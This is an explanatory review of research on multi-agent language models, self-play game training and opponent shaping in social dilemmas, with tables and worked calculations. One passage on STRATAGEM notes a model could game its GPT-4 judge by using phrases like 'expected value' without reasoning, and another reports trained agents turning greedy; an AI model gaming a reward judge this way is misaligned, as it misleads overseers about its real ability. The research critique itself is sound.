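Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single models and teams on questions that required combining several facts. Both had the same limit on thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions, for the single model and three of the five team designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps for different agents. In the ensemble, several agents answer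 independently and a judge picks one answer.

| Thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| **1,000** | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| **10,000** | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets, the single model was usually best or statistically tied for best. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions. At 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone, or 45.5% alone when the prompt encouraged longer thinking.

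The sequential teams explored more possibilities but tended to drift away from the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the team correctly answered 72 of the harder questions that the single model got wrong, and the single model correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be all the information available to a single model and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. A model that has C could write the same messages for itself and answer from them, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than that of an agent that sees only the messages:

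Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

The argument assumes that the model uses C perfectly, but real models often overlook or confuse things in long texts. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some tokens in the context with random ones. The single model did better when they replaced 30%, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70%. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single model still did better. This fits the BrowseComp results, where the swarm's lead shrank once the single agent had a way to deal with long texts.

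According to Tran and Kiela, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that, with equal computation, the benefits of teams come mainly with weaker models and on harder tasks, and shrink or even reverse as models improve.

Tran and Kiela, however, prompted their teams rather than training them jointly. Their results show that a team should be compared with a strong single model, but not how well a jointly trained team would do. For that comparison, the single model has to match the team in both training and computation at test time. Liu and colleagues' trained 7B model comes fairly close, since it is about as large as the two 3B models together and took about as long to answer. The Co-RL experiments also accounted for differences in computation.

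Systems trained on the same data can still differ greatly in how many turns they are allowed. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) trained a lead agent with 4 billion parameters that can call up to 10 subagents at a time, and a single agent with the same data and search tools. During training, the single agent could take 50 turns. The lead agent could take 10 turns and each subagent 20, so the team could use up to 2,000 subagent turns on one question.

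## Whether skills learned in self-play games carry over to other tasks

Games are a convenient source of practice for a language model because the rules determine the reward. Skill at a game like tic-tac-toe is rarely useful in itself, so researchers who train language models on games usually hope to improve other abilities too, such as mathematics or teamwork. But a model can raise its score in a game just by learning to make legal moves.

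### Self-play in a negotiation game

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, the game in which earlier models had drifted away from English. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. After exchanging messages, both privately submit the items they want. If the two lists are incompatible, both players score zero. The researchers used three versions of the reward, which weighted the other player's score by λ = 1 (cooperative), 0 (semi-competitive) or −1 (strictly competitive).

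In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers finetuned it to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores, instead of using the policy gradient. They also recruited 60 people online to play with the models and paid them 20 cents per point.

| | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
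| **Cooperative** | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| **Semi-competitive** | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Two copies of a model playing each other can average at most 15 in the cooperative version and 7.5 in the semi-competitive one. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored only 8.8 and 4.3 without training.

In the strictly competitive version of the game, the model learned to reach agreements with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4. This version is zero-sum, so a player who would lose from a deal has no reason to agree to it. The minimax theorem applies only to this version, but it describes equilibrium policies, which ten rounds of imitation might not produce.

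Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the other two versions to the models completing more agreements rather than bargaining better. GPT-3.5 initially reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games. It made up items, lost track of its own item values and submitted proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to.

In the semi-competitive games with people, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29. It dropped to −0.04 when the researchers left out games without an agreement, so later versions of the model scored no better than earlier ones in games that ended in an agreement.

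The quality of the deals supports the same conclusion. A deal is efficient if neither player could get more without the other getting less. The last two columns show the share of deals that were efficient, which is the share of all games that ended in an efficient deal divided by the share that ended in any deal.

| | Games with a deal, before | Games with a deal, after | Efficient deals, before | Efficient deals, after |
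|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-competitive, with people** | 13% | 77% | 67% | 64% |
| **Cooperative, with people** | 33% | 64% | 50% | 59% |
| **Semi-competitive, with a copy** | 7% | 96% | 32% | 48% |
| **Cooperative, with a copy** | 7% | 91% | 85% | 98% |

After training, the model reached deals with people much more often, but those deals were hardly more efficient. Deals between copies of the model became more efficient, perhaps because the copies had learned to share information in a way that suited each other.

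Finetuning on a few hundred examples could produce much of the same improvement as self-play. Finetuning on 300 successful games between people raised the model's score in semi-competitive games with people from 0.7 to 4.8, and two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn a negotiation game by self-play and then play it with strangers, but it did not test other tasks. Following instructions and keeping track of facts accurately help with almost any task, so a model that learned these skills from a game could also score higher on a mathematics test without having learned any strategy that applies to both.

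### Zero-sum games as practice for mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three competitive games and then tested them on mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, each player puts in one chip, receives one card and chooses whether to bet one more chip. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources that they value differently. At the end of each game, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and the game gives no other reward.

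One model plays both sides, which complicates the advantage. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 10% and loses 30%. Its average reward is 0.3, and the second player's is −0.3. An average over both players is always zero because the game is zero-sum, so subtracting it changes nothing. SPIRAL instead keeps a separate running average b for each game G and role p:

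b(G, p) ← α · b(G, p) + (1 − α) · R

A = R − b(G, p)

R is the player's reward and α determines how slowly the average changes. The paper calls this role-conditioned advantage estimation. In the example, this method gives the following advantages.

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| **Second player** | +1.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

Each player's result is compared with a separate average, so a draw counts as slightly below average for the first player and slightly above average for the second. This removes the noise that comes from the advantage of moving first. Without separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, going from about 2,000 characters per turn to almost none, and sometimes answered with only a move. Its score on reasoning tests dropped from 44% to 40%.

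To compare self-play with imitation, Liu and colleagues finetuned the same models on 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. The table shows the average over eight tests, six in mathematics and two that cover science and general knowledge.

| | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base** | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
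| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| **OctoThinker-8B-Base** | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Self-play improved all five models, although none of the training games contained a mathematics problem. Each model also scored higher on average after self-play than after imitation, though Llama did better after imitation on two of the eight tests.

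Only base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. The two models already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. OctoThinker initially scored 22.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. It probably failed to give a usable answer to some questions, and learning to give one would account for part of its rise to 33.8%.

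The results in games support this explanation. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a program that moved at random. It won 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, which was not one of its three training games. After practising any one of those three, it won at least 97.6% of Pig Dice games. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model also won 97.6%, without any self-play. The model probably learned little about dice from tic-tac-toe, but it could easily have learned to read the rules and submit a legal move.

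Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Because Kuhn poker is such a small game, this result makes it less likely that the model needed a broad set of strategies to improve.

### The reasoning patterns behind the gains

Liu and colleagues propose that the model learned ways of thinking useful in both games and mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three patterns in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It looked for regularities in 35% of games and 45% of solutions, and it calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

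Splitting a problem into cases and looking for patterns are ordinary mathematical techniques, so a model could use them more often without having learned them from a game. Counting how often the model uses them also doesn't show that it uses them correctly. In the paper's example of expected-value reasoning carrying over, the model has to average A + BC + DEF over all orderings of six numbers. It multiplies the average of B by the average of C, which would be valid if B and C were independent, but they aren't, because once B takes one of the six numbers, C must be one of the other five.

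Comparing opponents gives stronger evidence that the type of practice matters. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against a random player. Against a fixed copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving earlier than in self-play. Throughout self-play training, the model won just over half its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, so the opponent stayed about equally difficult. The researchers conclude that a fixed opponent lets the model succeed by exploiting particular weaknesses, whereas a copy that also improves forces it to keep reasoning.

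### MARSHAL adds a cooperative game

SPIRAL's games are all competitive. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and a cooperative one, Mini Hanabi. Mini Hanabi has eight cards in two colours and two ranks, and both players earn a reward of 1 for every card they play correctly, up to a total of 4.

The researchers started from Qwen3-4B, which already followed instructions and wrote out its reasoning. They trained three specialists, each on a different game, and a generalist on all three. Every model received 200 updates, but the generalist played 384 games per update, while each specialist played 128.

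MARSHAL changes GRPO in two ways. Like SPIRAL, it compares players only with others in the same role. It also gives each turn its own advantage, based on the rewards from that turn to the end of the game:

Aₖ = Rₖ − mean of all such returns for the same role

Here Rₖ is the sum of the rewards from turn k onwards. Suppose a player receives rewards of 1, 0 and 1 over three turns in one game of Mini Hanabi, and 0, 1 and 0 in another. The game totals are 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. The values of Rₖ are 2, 1, 1 in the first game and 1, 1, 0 in the second, with a mean of 1 across all six turns.

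| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game, one advantage for the whole game** | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **First game, MARSHAL** | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second game, one advantage for the whole game** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Second game, MARSHAL** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

MARSHAL no longer discourages the second turn of the second game, which earned a point, just because the rest of that game went badly. But the last turn of the first game also earned a point, and its advantage is zero because late turns have less left to earn than early ones and MARSHAL compares all turns with the same mean. MT-GRPO, a related method, compares rewards separately for each turn. Yuan and colleagues object that few games last long enough to give reliable averages for late turns, and their tic-tac-toe specialist did slightly better with MARSHAL's formula.

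Removing the separate turn advantages lowered the Hanabi specialist's score in its own game only slightly, from 55.6% to 53.2% of the maximum, although they ought to matter most in Hanabi, which awards points during the game. In tic-tac-toe, the game's reward arrives at the end, so every turn has the same return except for small bonuses for short and correctly formatted answers. Yuan and colleagues report a larger effect for the tic-tac-toe specialist and attribute it to the length of the game, but the bonuses are a more likely reason.

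The generalist improved at all three of the harder games used to test whether its skills carried over. On a scale from the worst observed result to the theoretical optimum, it gained 28.7 points in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. It gained 22.9 points in Simple Hanabi, which has a third colour, playing about 2.2 of the 6 cards correctly instead of 0.8. It improved much less in Connect Four, from about 16 to 20.

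### Training against a fixed expert

Yuan and colleagues also trained two specialists against fixed experts instead of copies of themselves. The tic-tac-toe expert was a search program, and the poker expert played the Nash equilibrium. The table gives the average of the results from moving first and moving second.

| | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tic-tac-toe, self-play** | 53.7 | 38.8 | 22.8 | 50.5 |
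| **Tic-tac-toe, fixed expert** | 65.0 | 46.0 | 13.0 | 34.9 |
| **Kuhn poker, self-play** | 47.7 | 50.8 | 20.2 | 45.0 |
| **Kuhn poker, fixed expert** | 0 | 45.9 | 0 | 0 |

The tic-tac-toe model that trained with the expert became better at beating that expert but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. This fits SPIRAL's finding that skills learned against fixed opponents carry over less to other tasks.

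The poker model probably scored zero for a different reason. It lost every game of tic-tac-toe, and even a player who moves at random would win or draw some, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers in any game except poker. A model learns little from playing an equilibrium opponent because its options in the difficult decisions earn the same on average. A player who holds the lowest card, for example, earns as much by bluffing as by not bluffing. When the model's choices make little difference to its winnings, the bonuses for short, correctly formatted answers have more influence on what it learns. The result is therefore evidence against training with an equilibrium opponent, but weaker evidence against fixed opponents in general.

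### Whether Hanabi teaches teamwork

Yuan and colleagues then placed their models in two existing systems in which several agents answer mathematics and science questions together. In AutoGen, the agents cooperate on an answer, while in MAD (multi-agent debate), two sides argue and a judge decides. The researchers conclude that the skills models learn from a game carry over to systems of the same type, whether cooperative or competitive.

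The claim depends on comparisons between models trained on different games. The Mini Hanabi column gives the share of the maximum score, and the other two columns give the average over seven tests.

| Training games | Mini Hanabi | AutoGen | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30.0 | 79.14 | 72.45 |
| **Tic-tac-toe** | 50.5 | 80.15 | 75.01 |
| **Kuhn poker** | 45.0 | 81.54 | 74.54 |
| **Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker** | 24.5 | 80.34 | 75.24 |
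| **Mini Hanabi** | 55.6 | 81.54 | 73.70 |
| **All three** | 54.3 | 82.15 | 75.96 |

In AutoGen, the Hanabi specialist scored exactly as high as the Kuhn poker specialist, which had never played a cooperative game. If training on Hanabi had built cooperative skills that training on poker can't, the Hanabi specialist should have scored higher.

The model trained on both competitive games, tic-tac-toe and poker, scored 1.8 points lower in AutoGen than the generalist, which also trained on Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues take this as proof that the cooperative game is necessary. But the model also scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained on poker alone, so adding tic-tac-toe seems to have hurt about two thirds as much as leaving out Hanabi. The generalist may also have had more practice, since it played 128 games of each kind per update.

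The Mini Hanabi scores are even harder to reconcile with the claim. Training on either tic-tac-toe or poker alone made the model much better at Hanabi, but training on both made it worse than the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues say that a model trained only on competitive games naturally fails to learn cooperation, yet the model trained only on tic-tac-toe improved four fifths as much as the one trained only on Hanabi. Large differences between training runs would explain this pattern, and repeating each run several times would show how large they are.

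Chance also affects the test scores. AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems but counts as much toward the average as tests with hundreds or thousands of questions. The generalist gained 10 points on AIME in AutoGen by solving 20 problems instead of 17. The Hanabi specialist solved three more problems than the untrained model on AIME and three more on AMC, another competition, which has 40 problems. These six problems account for its entire gain in the average. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of the average is around 1.6 points. Differences between models are somewhat more reliable because all the models answered the same questions, but a difference of one point is still too small to support a theory about which games teach which skills.

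In MAD, the competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist, as Yuan and colleagues predicted, but the margins of 0.8 and 1.3 points are again small.

### Other reasons for the improvement

The evidence that game training helped at all is stronger. All five trained models beat the untrained one in both systems, and a generalist based on Qwen3-8B gained 3.9 points in AutoGen and 2.6 in MAD. But higher team scores don't necessarily come from better teamwork, since the smaller generalist also gained 2.1 points when it answered alone, compared with 3.0 in AutoGen and 3.5 in MAD.

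Shorter answers may also explain some of the improvement. MARSHAL gives a bonus of up to 0.5 per turn for brevity, which shrinks to zero at 2,048 tokens. The tests cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, so a model that learned to think more briefly could finish more answers without reasoning any better. In AutoGen, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 88.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 93.4%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so something else probably lowered its score, perhaps the length limit. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 94.4%. In Mini Hanabi, a tic-tac-toe specialist trained without the bonus lost 20.4% of games because its answers were too long, compared with 9.6% for one trained with it. A control model that received the bonus but no reward for winning would show how much of the improvement comes from brevity.

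The best evidence for better teamwork is an analysis of failures in MAD on GPQA questions. Failures in which agents misunderstood or ignored each other fell by 11.5 percentage points, and problems such as formatting errors fell by about 7. Most of the first reduction came from agents staying on task and taking other agents' arguments into account. Yuan and colleagues also quote the model's reasoning. In Hanabi, it reasons about whether a hint means that it should play a card, and in AutoGen, about whether a colleague who has not ended the conversation is unsure of the answer. These examples show that the model reasons about other agents' intentions, but not that it learned to do so from Hanabi.

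*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooperative game that requires this kind of thinking more directly. A speaker and a listener see the same list of objects, and the speaker has to identify one of them by naming one feature per turn. If the list contains two smooth circles and a rough one, "circle" could mean any of the three. But a listener who assumes the speaker would have said "rough" for the rough one can rule it out. Both players earn more if they need fewer turns. The training method adds a term to each player's update that estimates how its choice will affect what the other player learns. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on this game and a competitive word game also improved on γ-bench, a collection of other strategic games.

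### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

SPIRAL rewards a win equally whether the player bet because "King beats Queen" or worked out the expected value of each choice. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that this teaches game-specific habits along with reasoning that could be useful elsewhere. They also point out that the rules of a game never change, while each step in a mathematics problem can create a new problem to solve.

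Their method has GPT-4 read a sample of the games and give two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for reasoning that uses general concepts, a clear structure and explicit principles. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent over the course of the game. The new advantage is

A = A_game · φ + 0.2 · ψ

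where A_game is the advantage that SPIRAL would use. Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.7. With φ = 1 and ψ = 1, the new advantage is 0.9. If the player won with a rule of thumb that works only in poker and its reasoning did not develop, φ and ψ are both 0, and the model learns nothing from the win.

The multiplication also affects losses. If a loss has an advantage of −1.3, general reasoning gets the full penalty while a game-specific rule of thumb gets none. The first term therefore makes the model learn more from games with general reasoning, whether it won or lost, but favours such reasoning only to the extent that it wins games. Only the second term rewards a style of reasoning regardless of the result.

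Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games with both methods, using SPIRAL's official code for the comparison. The AIME and AMC rows show how many problems each model solved.

| | Before training | SPIRAL | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024 (30 problems)** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **AIME 2025 (30 problems)** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **AMC 2023 (40 problems)** | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| **MATH500** | 65.8% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
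| **Minerva Math** | 24.3% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **GPQA** | 30.6% | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| **HumanEval (programming)** | 67.9% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

Stratagem did better than SPIRAL on eight of nine tests. The paper emphasises that Stratagem's AIME 2024 score doubled, but the increase came from three problems. The MATH500 result is more convincing because Stratagem solved 25 more of the 500 problems than SPIRAL did. On the programming test, rewarding only wins had already produced nearly all of the gain.

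Without ψ, the average over SPIRAL's eight tests drops from 43.3 to 40.8, so both scores seem to help. The researchers tried five weights on these tests and 0.2 did best, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

Using a learned judge brings back the risk that the model learns to get higher scores without reasoning better. GPT-4's instructions list phrases such as "expected value" and "by Bayes' theorem" as signs of good reasoning, and a model could learn to use the phrases without doing the calculations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave about 200 games similar scores, and five human experts also rated Stratagem's reasoning as more general than SPIRAL's. But they all applied essentially the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't rule that out. The mathematics and programming tests are better evidence because they check the answers.

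### Gains from uninformative rewards

According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, uninformative rewards can improve some Qwen models at mathematics, apparently by bringing out habits from pretraining. Game training could have the same effect. A Qwen model that practises poker might solve more problems because training encouraged it to reason step by step, not because it learned anything from poker.

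Liu and colleagues answer this objection by comparing opponents. Playing against a random opponent did not improve the model, and playing against a fixed one helped less than self-play, so they conclude that the improvement depends on an opponent that keeps adapting. Their results rule out the idea that any reward would produce the improvement. But the model still earns more for better moves against a random opponent, so the comparison doesn't test uninformative rewards. A more direct control would be to have the model play ordinary self-play games and then decide each winner by coin toss.

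The results for Llama are more informative because the objection concerns Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on all eight tests, which a peculiarity of Qwen models can't explain. However, the average gain was only 2.0 points, and imitating games had already given 1.1. OctoThinker, which is derived from Llama, gained 8.0 points, but as a base model it also had more to gain from learning how to answer. Self-play on games therefore probably has some general benefit, but a much smaller one than the headline figure of 10 points.

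Game training also teaches the model how to format its answers. Feng and colleagues' prompts tell the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, both in the games and in the mathematics tests. A base model that learns this format in tic-tac-toe has an advantage on the tests before it has learned any mathematics. To separate this benefit from the effect of learning strategy, researchers could compare self-play with the same amount of training on simple tasks that have the same format but no opponent.

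Two other teams have tested SPIRAL. Feng and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the original eight tests from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with the 10.5 that SPIRAL's developers reported. Half of the 4.4 points came from a single test, Minerva Math. Yuan and colleagues found gains over Qwen3-4B of 3.0 points when the model answered alone, 1.0 in MAD and 0.9 in AutoGen. Both teams were comparing SPIRAL with their own methods, so neither is neutral, and differences in settings may account for part of the gap. Still, both found an improvement even though they had no interest in making SPIRAL look good.

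## Whether trained cooperation survives conflicting interests

Agents that share a joint reward can't gain by taking advantage of each other, so their training doesn't show what they would do if they could. If two players meet only once in the prisoner's dilemma (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In a repeated game, each player can respond to what the other did, so even a player that cares only about its own reward can do better by cooperating.

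### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and each player discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round. The table compares three ways to play against tit-for-tat.

| Reply | Reward in each round | Return |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30.0 |
| **Defect every other round** | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 |
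| **Always defect** | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14.0 |

Always cooperating is the best reply. Compared with cooperating, a player who always defects gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Defecting every other round comes closer, and would beat cooperating if the discount factor were below 2/3, because an impatient player cares less about the punishment that follows.

Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium and each earn 3 per round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. The outcome a pair reaches depends on how the players learn.

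In theory, cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies back to the first round. But Piche and colleagues saw no difference between training language models on games of fixed length and on games of random length.

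### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two players learn only from their own rewards and start by tossing a coin in every round to decide whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. The advantage is −0.75 for cooperating and +0.75 for defecting, so the policy gradient makes both players defect more often. As the partner cooperates less, the difference in average reward shrinks from 1.5 to 1, but defecting always earns more.

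A partner that returns favours can make cooperation worthwhile, but only if it does so reliably. Against a partner that cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and 40% of the time after defection, always cooperating scores about 1.8 per round and always defecting scores 2.6. Both learners would need to reciprocate consistently before cooperation scored higher than defection, and until then every update pushes them towards defection.

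Early experiments with small networks fit this explanation. In 1996, Sandholm and Crites found that simple reinforcement learners tend to end up always defecting (cited in Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Foerster and others later found the same with policy gradients.

### Making inequality costly

A designer can change the rewards instead. With a joint reward, cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the partner does, so the agent never learns to punish a defector. Inequity aversion, an idea from economics, instead lowers an agent's reward when the two players' payoffs differ. If the agent earns X and its partner earns Y, the agent trains on

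R = X − μ · max(Y − X, 0) − ν · max(X − Y, 0)

where μ sets how much it dislikes being behind and ν how much it dislikes being ahead. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − 5ν, so cooperating is better if ν is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5μ and defecting yields 1, so defecting is always better. An inequity-averse agent can therefore prefer to cooperate with cooperators and still refuse to be exploited.

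This doesn't guarantee that two such agents will learn to cooperate. With ν = 0.5 and μ = 0, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so agents that start by cooperating half the time would still drift into mutual defection. A larger ν makes cooperation easier to reach.

### LOLA and opponent shaping

Opponent shaping changes how the agent learns without changing the rewards. An ordinary learner looks for the policy that does best against its partner's current policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method that looks for the policy that will do best after the partner's next update.

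Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and its partner, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). As *LOQA* (2024) summarises the method, LOLA instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step, η is its learning rate and the gradient is with respect to θ₂. The step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent treats it. LOLA includes this influence when it computes the agent's update.

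Suppose the partner cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, and has a learning rate of 0.2. If the agent always defects, the partner's average reward rises as the partner cooperates less, so one update lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.3. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner's average reward rises as the partner cooperates more, so one update raises the probability to 0.9. The table ignores the first round of each game.

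| Agent's policy | Agent's reward before the update | Partner cooperates after the update | Agent's reward after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 3.00 | 30% | 2.20 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.25 | 90% | 2.89 |

An ordinary learner would choose defection because it earns more before the opponent updates its policy. LOLA accounts for that update and favours tit-for-tat, although in practice it makes small changes to one policy instead of comparing two complete ones. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

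LOLA assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA also requires too much computation for language models, since the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a much cheaper way to shape a partner. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more return it expects from it. The agent can then influence the partner by changing how well the partner's actions pay. After some approximations, this comes down to one extra term in the agent's advantage:

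A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + β · γ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ

A¹ₜ is the agent's ordinary advantage in round t, and A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round. The sum adds up the agent's own advantages over all earlier rounds k, and the discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight. The constant β sets the weight of the extra term, and β = 0 gives the ordinary policy gradient.

If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive, and the extra term makes actions that benefit the partner more likely. A negative sum, which means the agent has done badly, makes actions that harm the partner more likely.

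Take the two coin-tossing players again, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each earns 2.25 per round on average, so the agent's advantage in the first round is its reward minus 2.25. In the second round, cooperating has an average advantage of −0.75 for the agent and +1.75 for the partner. If both players cooperated in the first round, the agent's advantage there was 0.75, and the new advantage of cooperating again is

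−0.75 + 1 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.75) × 1.75 = +0.31

The same calculation for all four possible first rounds gives the following results.

| First round | Agent's advantage in that round | New advantage of cooperating next | New advantage of defecting next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | +0.75 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | +2.75 | +3.15 | −3.15 |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | −2.25 | −3.94 | +3.94 |
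| **Both defected** | −1.25 | −2.52 | +2.52 |

In every case, the update makes the agent more likely to copy the partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does. With a weight of β = 0.5, however, the extra term after mutual cooperation would be only 0.53, less than the 0.75 the agent loses by cooperating.

Duque and colleagues trained small networks this way on 16-round games, and the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. They also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term can steer agents away from it early in training but has no effect once they have settled there.

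The formula uses the partner's advantages, so whoever trains the agents must have access to both players' rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds up the extra terms for all the other agents.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

Unlike small networks, which start out choosing at random, language models learn from a great deal of text about cooperation, and their makers train them to be helpful. They might therefore avoid the trap that caught the small networks. Piche and colleagues tested this on three ten-round social dilemmas, games in which each player has a reason to be selfish but everyone does worse if all are selfish.

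The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. The prompts labeled the actions A and B and did not include the game's name, so that the models couldn't simply rely on text about it in their training data.

In Split No-Comm, a version of the negotiation game without messages, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both know all the values. Each player asks for any number of each item, and if the requests exceed the supply, the players receive shares in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten of each item. Hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 1 to both. If both players ask for everything, each gets half, worth 60 points. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls equally, each gets 105.

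Trust-and-Split adds communication. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, sends one message and then asks for some of ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5.

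The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary multi-agent GRPO, in which each agent learns from its own reward. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model ended training less cooperative than it started. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

When each agent instead received the sum of both rewards, pairs in Trust-and-Split earned 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. But these agents had never needed to defend themselves. When paired with greedy agents, they earned only 17.5 points, while their partners earned 50.6. A greedy agent earns more than 17.5 when paired with another greedy agent.

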